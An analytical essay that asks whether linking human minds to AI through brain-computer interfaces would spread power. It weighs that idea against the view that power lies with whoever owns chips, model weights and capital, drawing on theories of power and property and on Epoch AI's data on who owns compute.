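# Owning compute and capital versus augmenting individual minds as the basis of power

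## The proposal to spread power by linking minds to AI

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer by recording or stimulating brain activity. Surgeons have implanted BCIs in small numbers of people, mostly to help those with paralysis use a computer. Several prominent technologists think BCIs could one day link ordinary people to artificial intelligence so closely that each person would think with it. They argue that if billions of people had this link, power over AI would not end up with a few companies and governments.

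A difficulty for this proposal is that AI runs on machines that somebody owns. If power over AI comes from owning chips, data centers, models and the capital that pays for them, then linking a person's mind to the system may give them a better tool without any control over it. The proposal implies that society should speed up neural engineering, whereas the ownership view implies that it should change who owns these assets.

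### How an AI system reaches its user

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights until the output is good. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can then run the model, which is called inference. When a user sends a message to a data center, software splits it into tokens (units of text, each roughly three quarters of an English word), and chips compute the reply one token at a time. The hardware used for training and inference, mostly specialized chips in data centers, is usually called compute. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Most of their developers keep the weights private, though some companies publish theirs as open-weight models that others can run on their own hardware.

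A brain-computer interface would let a person send an intention and receive an answer without typing or reading. The inference would still run on someone else's chips, unless the model were small enough to run on hardware the person owned. The proposal depends on neural coupling, a link between brain and AI system close enough for the person to use the system as part of their own thinking. No such link exists yet.

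### Who made the proposal

The idea of merging people with computers is older than today's AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

Kurzweil had forecast that humans would merge with AI, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, argued that the merger would affect who held power. He founded the BCI company Neuralink in 2016, and in the 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk* he described its long-term aim as symbiosis with AI. This would bring "a sort of democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize intelligence in purely digital form. He also feared that humans would end up like gorillas and chimpanzees, confined to small corners of the world by a smarter species.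 Musk said phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on human cognition, and he thought an implant that did the job better was probably about a decade away.

Musk returned to the political half of the argument at a Neuralink demonstration in August 2020, which CleanTechnica covered in *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”*. He expected the device to be expensive at first and its price to fall later to a few thousand dollars. His fullest statement is an undated remark on organism.earth, a website that collects quotations. He said that the interface would give superhuman cognition to "anyone who wants", and that people would be able to afford it because it would vastly increase their earning power. If billions of people did it, he said, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will".

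Musk added that this was the theory. His point about earnings is weaker than it sounds. One person with superhuman cognition among ordinary workers could earn a very high wage, but once billions of people offer the same cognition, it is no longer scarce, and it isn't clear that any of them would earn much more for having it.

Sam Altman (2017), who leads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a different reason for merging with AI in his essay *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI had better be one team. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were steering people's behaviour while people improved the algorithms. It might continue through electrodes, or through everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. The essay does not discuss how power is distributed among people.

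That theme appears in *The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published in June 2025. He proposed solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want) and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He also imagined that high-bandwidth BCIs might arrive in the 2030s and that some people would choose to "plug in". His stated goal was to distribute *access* to superintelligence. Access lets people use something that somebody else owns and may stop providing, while ownership includes the rights to exclude others and take the income. Altman's language was milder still in May 2026, when he said OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people". The Nation (2026) found that statement hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay.

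Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the most developed version of this proposal. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he argued that somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government is strong enough to catch every small group with a few chips. He reasoned that people using tools with their hands could not compete with such a system, so they would need to cooperate more closely with computers. He saw brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) as the natural next step because they would shorten the communication loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he described the choice as one between AI superintelligence and human superintelligence. Even if AI killed nobody and no tyrant seized it, he said, without merging with AI humans would be pets with no say in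 the future.

CryptoSlate's *Buterin sees benefit of ‘uploading’ minds and need for open-source innovation* reports that Buterin also worried that merging minds with AI could give more power to people who already have plenty. He argued that a security-focused open-source movement should lead the work, rather than closed corporations and venture capital funds. Anyone may inspect, copy and run open-source technology, so his proposal already sets a condition on who controls the link, which is a large concession.

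Less prominent advocates include the engineer Trent McConaghy. In *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he calls for faster BCI development as an answer to superintelligence, which he put at perhaps three to ten years away. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues for an accelerated "fusion of man and machine"; its author finds it hard to see how humans will otherwise keep their grasp on the world.

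### Merge Labs

In January 2026, Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in its seed round, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). TechInformed relays a valuation of roughly $850 million, and Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* cites a report that OpenAI was the largest investor. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman among the founders "in a personal capacity", alongside the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

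Merge Labs wants to avoid implants in brain tissue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) describes a design that would connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and carry information by ultrasound. OpenAI will work with the company on AI models for the science. Because signals from the brain are noisy and incomplete, Merge Labs also plans an AI operating system that interprets what the user intends. If that plan succeeds, users' thoughts will pass through a company's software before producing a result.

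OpenAI justified its investment in Merge Labs as a way for "anyone to seamlessly interact with AI" and made no claim about spreading power. Gend's *OpenAI's Investment in Merge Labs Enhances Human Potential*, a vendor's blog post, describes Merge Labs as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, that promises broadly accessible devices. Merge Labs is still the kind of venture-funded company that Buterin hoped would not lead the field. Bloomberg reports that investors foresee people who are willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's phrase "anyone who wants".

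### What brain-computer interfaces do today

Brain-computer interfaces began as a medical technology and remain mostly medical. *Neuralink* (Zou, Sehgal and Sundar, 2025) dates the first human implant to 1998, about two decades after Jacques Vidal coined the term, and counts some twenty years of mainly academic work before companies began regulated trials. In a typical system, electrodes record the activity of neurons, and software learns which patterns match which intended movements and turns them into commands for a cursor or robotic arm. Much of the recent progress has come from the software. The MIT essay *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) credits machine learning, not better electrodes, with a demonstration in which brain signals reanimated a leg. It also warns that careless development could lead people to lose sovereignty over their own minds.

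Neuralink had implanted 26 people by about the middle of 2026, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor's post, but it fits earlier counts. Neurotech Reports (2025) reported seven users in June 2025, and The Debrief reported 21 in early 2026. The hospital's own report, UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, confirms that seven of the patients had their surgery in London in late 2025. The worldwide number of people with implants from all companies is higher, since Neurotech Reports also put Neuralink far behind an older company, Blackrock Neurotech, in implanted users.

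One of Neuralink's main trials lets people with quadriplegia control computers and robotic arms, and the other decodes words for people with severe speech impairment. Other devices send signals into the nervous system to treat hearing loss and Parkinson's disease. All of these restore functions lost to illness or injury, and none raises general cognitive ability, meaning how well a person reasons, learns and remembers across tasks. Neural coupling would instead require an AI system's output to reach the brain in a form the person could think with.

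Scale is a separate obstacle. Musk has announced "high-volume" production of implants. Carolina Aguilar, who runs the competitor INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, told The Debrief she takes this to mean hundreds a year, rising to the low thousands and eventually perhaps tens of thousands. Even at 100,000 a year, reaching one billion people would take 10,000 years. Production could speed up enormously. A device that doesn't require surgery would also change this estimate, which is one reason to take Merge Labs' approach seriously.

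### The argument step by step

None of the proponents sets the case out formally, but Musk's remarks, with Buterin's reasoning to fill the gaps, come to something like this:

1. If a few companies or governments hold AI far more capable than any unaided person, power concentrates in their hands.
2. Neural coupling would give each person who has it ability on the level of that AI.
3. Ability brings power: people who can work out and do more can better get what they want and resist what they don't.
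4. Therefore, if billions of people were coupled to AI, power would spread among them.

Buterin gave the best reason for premise 1 in the 80,000 Hours interview. If all AI systems improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between their holders stay the same. If the rate itself rises, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. If improvement comes as one sudden leap, the first to make it could take everything. In the last two cases, a small early lead would matter a great deal, and so would when ordinary people got their link to AI.

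Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, objected that the competitive pressure that pushes people to adopt AI would also push them to drop the human part. He compared this to flying from New York to London as fast as possible, where building the machine around a bird would only slow it down. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in human affairs depends on social and political skill, for which evolution has prepared people well. He added that developers already build AI out of text and video that humans made. That is a fair answer for the near term, but Buterin conceded that competition might still remove the human part later. Wiblin also doubted that BCIs would be ready before dangerous AI was, and Neuralink's total of 26 patients two years later does not ease that doubt.

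Another problem is that power comes from *holding* AI in premise 1 but from *using* AI, or from the ability that use confers, in premise 3. A proponent can reconcile the premises by arguing that holders are powerful only because nobody else can use their AI, so general use would end their advantage. A sceptic will reply that holders keep an advantage even when everyone uses AI, because they set the terms of use and can cut off access.

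### The rival thesis

Sceptics argue that power lies with whoever owns the chips, data centers, weights and capital, because the owners decide who gets AI, how much of it, and at what price. On this view, a person whose mind is linked to AI would still be a customer, though one with an unusually intimate connection to it, and even billions of such customers would not control it.

Some of the best support for this view comes from Altman. In *American Equity*, which he published ten days before *The Merge*, he wrote that automation by default concentrates wealth "(and therefore power) in a tiny number of hands". His remedy there was to give every adult US citizen an annual share of GDP, with the total rising in the long run to 10 to 20% of GDP, and it did not involve linking minds to AI. In September 2025 he imagined that 10 gigawatts of compute might be enough either to cure cancer or to tutor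 every student on earth, and said that if compute stayed scarce, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize". He wanted to build enough compute to avoid that choice, but until someone does, the people who run the data centers will make it. ChainCatcher attributes to Buterin the related claim that the producers of technology gain from it and the consumers do not.

Altman claimed in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. That alone favours the proponents, since a user with a tenth of the compute would be only one step behind. But he also claimed that value grows faster than exponentially as intelligence increases. Exponential growth would cancel out the logarithm, so faster growth means that beyond some point, doubling the resources would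 more than double the value. Altman meant value to society, which leaves open how much of it an owner could keep. Still, if he is right, equal access to a modest system would leave people far behind the owners of a large one.

Which thesis is right is largely a factual question. Premise 1 depends on who owns compute and models now, and on how readily capital becomes political influence. Premise 2 depends on what users can still do after a provider cuts them off, whether there is enough compute to augment everyone, and what legal control people have over their implants and neural data. Assessing premise 3 requires a definition of power, evidence on whether cognitive ability has historically brought people political power, and an estimate of what augmented workers could win by withholding their labor. If the rival thesis holds up against this evidence, spreading power means spreading ownership,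 and the practical question is which arrangements could transfer it.

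## What power is and when ability adds to it

The plausibility of premise 3 of the proposal, that ability brings power, depends on which kind of power its defenders mean. Power *to* do something is a capacity to bring about effects that matter, such as curing an illness or winning a court case. One party has power *over* another when it can affect how the other acts or lives. People who become ten times as capable gain power to do things almost by definition, but they may gain no power over anyone else and may not escape the power others have over them. Musk's hope that billions of linked people would decide humanity's future together is mostly about power over people, since it requires that no small group can override the rest.

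### Getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in a way that later writers have often argued with: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A police officer who makes traffic turn off at an intersection has power over the drivers, but someone who stands on an American street corner and commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep right anyway. Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98.

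Dahl also separated the base of someone's power, the resources they could draw on, from the means by which they use it and the scope of behaviour it affects. A US president's veto is part of a base, and the threat to use it is a means. He described the base as "inert" until somebody exploits it. Cognitive ability and capital both belong to the base, so neither amounts to power until it changes what other people do. Dahl saw no satisfying way to add up power across different scopes. He asked whether a professor who can bring ten students to a Friday exam has more power than a police department that stops half the drivers near his office from parking too long, and thought any answer would be arbitrary unless the two relationships were comparable. Asking whether linked minds would be powerful is similarly unhelpful without specifying over whom and in what.

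Dahl and his colleagues studied power by recording who won open disputes. In *Power* (2005), whose core dates from 1974, the social theorist Steven Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view and adds two more dimensions. In the second, which he takes from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, powerful people keep awkward issues from coming up for decision. In the third, they shape what others believe and want, so that grievances never form. Lukes asks whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to give others the desires you want them to have (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013).

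An AI company might use the first kind of power to win a fight over regulation, and the second to keep the question of who sets its users' limits off the agenda. The third kind matters most for neural coupling. Merge Labs plans software that interprets what a user intends, and a link close enough to help a person think may also be close enough to influence what that person wants. People normally use their own judgment to resist manipulation, but here any improvement in their judgment would come through a channel the provider runs.

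The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected to this view because an analyst who claims to know people's real interests better than they do can dismiss any evidence that they disagree. Lukes grants that talk of "false consciousness" can sound patronizing but still defends the idea. Polsby's objection is weaker when the thing suspected of shaping people's wants is a neural link rather than a whole culture, since a person could switch the link off for a month and see whether they still wanted the same things.

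Lukes also corrected his 1974 definition of power as affecting someone contrary to their interests. He accepted that power is a capacity, which its holder may never need to use. He also accepted that people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others, so domination is only one form of power.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination also treats unused power as power. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2019) quotes his definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the second is in a position to make. A slaveholder who treats the people he owns gently still dominates them, because only his goodwill protects them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and his allies deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination,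 and ask for an outside check that removes the option of interfering or puts it out of consideration.

By this definition, a company that gave everyone excellent AI on generous terms would still dominate its users if it could cut them off whenever it liked, even if it never did. The users would gain real abilities, but keeping them would depend on the company.

Critics reply that the definition is too broad. A gentle giant could beat up his neighbours, and a devoted carer could harm her patient, yet it seems odd to accuse either of domination. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman suggests counting only actual or attempted interference. Pettit's defenders can answer that the capacity that matters is the capacity to interfere without risking punishment. A carer who would go to prison for hurting a patient lacks a slaveholder's impunity. That seems right, and it makes the law very important for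 AI providers, because a company that faced heavy penalties for disconnecting people without cause would dominate them much less.

Pettit and Frank Lovett, another theorist in this tradition, have disagreed about what sort of check is enough. Lovett argued that publicly known and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people subject to them did not help write them. Pettit wants those people to control the power that governs them. If a company drafted its terms of service alone and courts strictly enforced them, the terms would meet Lovett's standard but not Pettit's.

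### Dependence on a provider

Lovett's early work also made domination depend on how much a person would lose by leaving. A worker who can easily find an equally good job has little to fear from a boss. The sociologist Richard Emerson had already generalized this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which holds that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as it becomes easier to get elsewhere, counting what B would lose by switching. Emerson left the exact mathematical form to be determined by experiment.

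Emerson thought it was a mistake to treat power as an attribute of a person, because someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He left personal skills and wealth out of his general theory because what matters in one relationship may be irrelevant in another. This complicates premise 3. An abler person gains power over others only if they come to need something from her, and becomes less subordinate to them only if she comes to need less from them.

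An AI provider has almost no power over a customer who pays a monthly fee to have a few letters polished, because she can write letters herself and several rivals offer the same service. If she instead thinks through the service all day, using an implant that works only with that company's software, she wants what the provider controls far more and can't get it elsewhere. The provider still depends on her very little, since she is one of millions of customers. Neural coupling has made her more capable and has also increased the provider's power over her. That power would grow less, or not at all, if equally good alternatives appeared at the same time, so the number of providers and the ease of switching between them matter at least as much as the quality of the link.

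Emerson's own example of a lopsided network is a single lender and many home builders who need capital. Each builder depends on the lender, who can do without any one of them. He identified four changes that would restore balance, and each has a counterpart for AI subscribers:

- The weaker party can want less, as when subscribers decide to do without the service. This becomes harder as the service becomes more useful.
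- They can find other sources. Subscribers could move to a rival company or run an open-weight model on hardware they own.
- They can make the stronger party value the relationship more, often by offering prestige, which costs little to give.
- They can form a coalition, so that the provider faces one large customer instead of millions of small ones. Emerson's example is the organization of workers.

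Greater ability could plausibly help people with the second and the fourth, by letting them set up their own systems or organize a mass cancellation. Emerson also described cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. This leaves the imbalance of power in place. A subscriber who stops minding what the provider asks of her is more comfortable but just as dependent. The result resembles Lukes's third dimension, though it can happen without anyone planning it.

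### A contest for influence

Emerson's rule deals with one relationship at a time. Many political decisions involve a large number of parties who all want different outcomes, and there what counts is how much influence each has compared with the others. Suppose that each party's weight in a decision, such as how a country regulates AI, is:

weight = abilityᵃ × capitalᵇ

A party's share of influence is its weight divided by the total weight of everyone involved. Economists use similar formulas, called contest success functions, to study lobbying and conflict. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) applies one to two unequal rivals who fight several battles at once, and calls the exponent "discriminatory power". The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

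If both exponents are 1, a person's weight is their capital multiplied by their ability. An owner with capital of 100 faces ten people with capital of 1 each, and everyone has ability 1. The owner's weight is 100 and the ten people's combined weight is 10, so the owner holds 100/110 of the influence, or 91%. If everyone's ability rises tenfold, the weights become 1,000 and 100, and the owner still holds 91%. The ten people can do far more than before, which is an absolute gain, but their relative position is the same. If only the ten people's ability rises tenfold, their combined weight becomes 100 and they hold 50%.

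They reach it if they act together. Separately, each has 5%, and the owner is ten times as influential as any one of them. If the ten want different things, the owner can win by siding with whichever is most useful.

Proponents of neural coupling can fairly object that this starts from the wrong point, because the owner already has AI that other people lack. If the owner has ability 10 and everyone else has ability 1, the owner holds 99% of the influence. Linking the other ten people to the same AI reduces this to 91%. Their share grows from 1% to 9%, a large improvement that might decide whether a society has any opposition at all. But with these exponents their share can't rise further, because once abilities are equal, shares of influence are the same as shares of capital.

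Hobbes made a similar point in the seventeenth century, in a passage of *Leviathan* reprinted in *Module 5*, an online course text. He wrote that a person's worth depends on the need and judgment of others and is "not absolute". A good general is worth a lot in wartime and little in peace. By the same reasoning, a clever adviser would be worth less in a world where everyone has one.

The exponents determine how much a difference in each resource affects a person's weight. If *a* is 1, doubling someone's ability doubles their weight. If *a* is 0, ability makes no difference. If *b* is below 1, the same capital carries more weight when spread over many people than when one person holds it. If *b* is above 1, the reverse is true. The table shows what happens to the ten when they alone become ten times as able.

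| Ability exponent *a* | Capital exponent *b* | Joint share of the ten before | Joint share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9% | 24% |
| 2 | 1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 1% |

Much of the dispute between the two theses is therefore about the size of *a* and *b*. Someone who thinks ability usually outweighs money will expect a neural link to change politics much more than someone who thinks the reverse. Historical evidence on whether more able groups gained political power bears on *a*, and evidence on what wealth buys in politics bears on *b*. But even if *a* is large, raising everyone's ability by the same factor does not change anyone's share of influence, because the factor appears in every weight and cancels out. In this model, ability spreads influence only when it rises by a larger factor for people without capital than for owners.

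The cancellation depends on the assumption that ability multiplies capital. If weight is instead ability *plus* capital, the owner starts with 101 and the ten with 2 each, so the owner holds 83%. After everyone's ability rises tenfold, the owner has 110, the ten have 11 each, and the owner's share falls to 50%. In this version universal augmentation spreads influence, because ability can stand in for capital. Which version is closer to the truth probably varies by task. Persuading a neighbour takes little capital, so ability can substitute for it. Running a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and a clever person without any can't run one.

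The model also assumes that everyone commits all their resources. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position because it is rational for them to fight harder, and he used this to explain why politics sometimes redistributes income from rich to poor. If the owner in the example commits only a tenth of its capital while the ten commit all of theirs, the two sides are level at 50% before anyone becomes abler. Hirshleifer added that the richer side gains when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in resources brings a large advantage in results. Owners who thought they might lose control of their AI would also have a strong reason to commit the rest of their capital.

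### Gains that don't come out of someone else's share

The strongest reply in defense of the proposal is that politics is only partly a contest for shares of influence. If everyone can do ten times as much, people with 9% of the influence may still live longer and better than people with 30% did before. Abler citizens could also create new resources, including capital of their own, which the model leaves out by keeping capital fixed. They might catch abuses that would otherwise stay hidden. *Studying Power*, a page on the sociology website Who Rules America, lists as a basic axiom that powerful people overreach, cut corners and alienate their followers. A population that notices quickly can hold them to account.

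Coordination may be the most important of these gains, because the ten people in the example got to 50% only by acting together. Theorists of domination have asked when a crowd counts as a powerful group. A classroom of students could physically drive out their professor, but the professor has little to worry about because no student expects the others to join in. By contrast, the diners in an expensive restaurant can count on each other and the staff to remove a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet. Lovett calls a group like the diners a "latent team", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meaning that its members have solved the problem of acting together or are about to. AI-level help with finding allies, drafting agreements and checking who has kept them might turn a crowd into a latent team.

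Owners would get the same help, and could use it to divide their opponents or hide what they are doing. But a handful of owners can already coordinate easily, so they have much less to gain from better coordination than a billion strangers do. This difference favours the proposal, and it doesn't cancel out as equal gains in ability do. The advantage is greatest if the owners don't also run the system through which the strangers talk to each other.

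### An abler population without a vote

A hard case for the reply is a country where everyone has become ten times more capable but the law lets only a small ruling group vote. The people who can't vote would understand their situation very well, but it is unclear how much they could do about it.

Lukes borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's checklist of reasons why subordinate people put up with their position, and greater ability would weaken some of them. Some people do not recognize their own interests, and greater ability should help with that. Some lack the means to resist, and better coordination would supply a few. Others are already resisting covertly and would become better at it. But Tilly's list also includes force, which is no weaker against abler people, and the possibility that subordinate people get enough in return to acquiesce. An abler population might accept such a bargain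 more readily because it could work out precisely what it would lose in a revolt.

Abler people who cannot change the rules they live under could still win protection against officials' whims. Lovett imagines a subordinate group that cannot challenge its rulers directly and asks only that the rulers write down their privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rulers agree, since the rules favour them anyway. Abler people would be good at demanding such rules and using them in court, but the rules could still be as unjust as those of apartheid South Africa.

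Gädeke's example of the mugger shows the same gap between capacity and standing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man who has just escaped slavery in the American South robs an elderly slaveholder. He is the stronger of the two in that encounter, but law and custom treat him as property whatever he does to the slaveholder.

The contest model can include standing as a further multiplier between 0 and 1. If a law cuts the standing of the ten people to a tenth, and they alone become ten times abler, the two changes cancel when both exponents are 1, and the ten are back at 9%. If each of the eleven people instead has one vote and the majority decides, the ten have 10 of the 11 votes, or 91%, without becoming any abler. Money and talent can sway votes, so real elections are less equal than that, but votes are counted without extra weight for either.

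People without a vote have power over their rulers only through what the rulers need from them. By Emerson's rule, greater ability gives these people more power if the rulers depend on their work, taxes or military service, because abler workers and soldiers are harder to replace. Their threat to withhold these contributions has some force, but it loses that force if the rulers own AI systems that can do the same work, because even people ten times abler would then have little that the rulers need.

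## Who owns compute and models

Whether the owners of AI still need other people depends partly on who the owners are and what they own. No single party owns a whole AI system. One company may own the chips, another the building that houses them, and a third the model's weights, while a group of banks has lent the money. Each has some say over what a user can do.

### The rights that make up ownership

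The legal philosopher Tony Honoré gave the standard account of ownership in his essay *Ownership* (1961), which lists eleven "incidents" that go with full ownership of a thing. An owner may possess the thing and keep others out, use it, decide who else uses it and how, take the income it produces, and sell or destroy it. An owner also has security against losing it by force, can leave it to heirs, holds it without a time limit, and must not use it to harm others. Creditors can seize it to settle the owner's debts, and any right the owner has lent out returns when the loan ends.

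Lawyers often call ownership a bundle of rights, because an owner can hand over some of them and keep the rest. A landlord gives up the use of a flat for a year, collects the rent and gets the flat back. Honoré did not think someone needed all of these rights to count as an owner. A chatbot subscriber has only access to the model, which is much less than a tenant has.

In *Property and Sovereignty* (1927), the philosopher Morris Cohen argued that the right to keep others out is political. Roman law distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a ruler's power over people, but Cohen held that the first always contains some of the second. If the law lets an owner withhold something a neighbour needs, the owner can set conditions for supplying it, and so gains some power over what the neighbour does. As in Emerson's later rule, this power grows with the neighbour's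 need, so the owner of a village's only well can ask far more than the owner of a painting. Cohen accepted property but thought that, like government, it needed justification and limits.

Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer, argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that the state shapes wage bargains by enforcing property rights. A man with no land and no food needs money to eat, because the law forbids him to take food that belongs to somebody else. He can usually get money only by working for a wage, so he accepts an employer's conditions that he would otherwise refuse, even though nobody has threatened him. Hale applied the same reasoning to workers, who put pressure on employers by withholding labor, and he noted that calling pressure coercive does not condemn it. On his account, people's incomes depend on how much harm each side can do by withholding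 what it has.

A defender of property can object that refusing to share something leaves other people no worse off than if it had never existed, so an AI company that turns a customer away takes nothing from them. This is a good objection when the customer is new, but it is weaker once they have rebuilt their work, and perhaps their habits of thought, around the service, because losing it then leaves them worse off than if they had never started using it.

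Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, updates Cohen's idea by describing the large technology companies as exercising "private governance". He sees the greatest risk where four conditions occur together: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they can't easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. His article is a narrative review with no new data, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. The first two conditions would hold for a person whose neural link was tied to one company's software, and whether the other two held would depend on law and contract.

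### From the brain to the data center

Suppose someone with a neural link asks a question by thinking it. The implant sends neural recordings to decoder software, which sends the request through a cloud account to a model whose weights run on chips in a data center. Yet another company may own the power supply. The table shows who typically holds each right at each layer. Contracts and national laws vary, and the first three rows extrapolate from today's medical devices.

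| Layer | Who may use it | Who manages it and can exclude others | Who takes the income | Who can sell it | What attaching a brain transfers to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | The wearer | The wearer can refuse it; the maker controls updates | The maker | In practice nobody, while it is in the body | Possession of the device, and sometimes title |
| Neural recordings | Usually the maker, and the wearer where law or contract allows | Usually the maker | The maker | The maker, within privacy law | Nothing; the person supplies them |
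| Decoder software | The wearer, under licence | The maker | The maker | The maker | Nothing |
| Cloud account | The account holder | The AI provider | The AI provider | Usually nobody without the provider's consent | Only the permission any subscriber gets |
| Model weights | The developer and any cloud company hosting the model; anyone, if open-weight | The developer; nobody, if open-weight | The developer, sometimes shared with the host | The developer | Nothing |
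| Chips | The cloud company and its tenants | The cloud company, within its leases | The cloud company, after paying lenders | The legal owner, subject to lenders' claims | Nothing |
| Data center and power supply | The operator and its tenants | The operator, and the utility for power | The landlord and the utility | The landlord and the utility | Nothing |

A person who gets a brain-computer link gains a device, but the link also creates a valuable new stream of data that the company will usually hold, though neural data laws may change this. For the rest of the system, the person still has only permission to use it, and the link makes that permission much more useful but no more secure.

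Advocates such as Buterin would answer that people should run open-weight models on hardware they own. They would then hold the rights to use, exclude and manage for both the hardware and the model, and no provider could cut off their access. But those rights would come from buying the hardware and downloading the weights, so a neighbour who typed questions into an identical machine would have the same rights without an implant. The approach also depends on how much compute each person could afford.

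Advocates rarely mention that treating ownership as a bundle of rights also helps their proposal, because a legislature can change one right and leave the others alone. Penalties for groundless disconnection, for example, would limit a provider's right to exclude users but let it keep the income, much as tenancy law does for landlords. If such penalties made users secure enough, the sceptics' claim that only ownership counts would be too strong.

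### Who owns the chips

The best public figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the AI compute in its dataset at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the most, with about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies own just over 5%.

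An H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chip. Epoch AI takes the maximum number of 8-bit operations (a low-precision form of arithmetic) a chip can perform per second and divides it by the H100's maximum. Google's recent TPUv7 chip scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI first estimates how many of each type the manufacturers have sold, mostly from their revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips made by Nvidia, which made most of them, among buyers. For this it uses Nvidia's statements that the biggest cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue, along with analysts' estimates of each company's share, and checks the results against what the companies say they spend on equipment. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center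 sales in 2025 and Meta for about 13%. Epoch counts Google and Amazon as the owners of all the chips they each design. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range.

Epoch's estimate leaves out early 2026, because the data for that period were not final, and it does not count chips smuggled into China. It also includes chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch has separately given the five companies' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the level is uncertain by several points. These weaknesses seem unlikely to overturn the main finding. Total sales came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the five companies' 71% share is about 14 million. For them to own less than half, Epoch would have to have missed more than 8 million H100-equivalents. The smuggling estimate it cites for 2024 is a little over 100,000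 chips.

Two other limits matter more for linked minds. Epoch AI warns that its unit works best for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck. People thinking with AI would need inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory. Epoch also defines ownership informally. Some chips that it credits to a technology company legally belong to a joint venture or an outside investor, and others are collateral for loans.

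Lenders are becoming more important. The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital expenditures than their operations bring in, so they need outside funding. By Honoré's list, their creditors also have a claim on the chips, but it matters only if a borrower stops paying.

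Ownership could also spread out again. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, and ABC Color's *El gasto mundial en servicios en la nube crece un 55 %* (2026) reports that specialist firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius are among the fastest-growing cloud providers. For now, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 61% of the cloud market, according to the same article. It also cites the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's finding that emerging economies have only 17% of the cloud zones equipped for AI. Many of the billions of people whom Musk hopes to link live in those countries, and their thoughts would depend on machines abroad.

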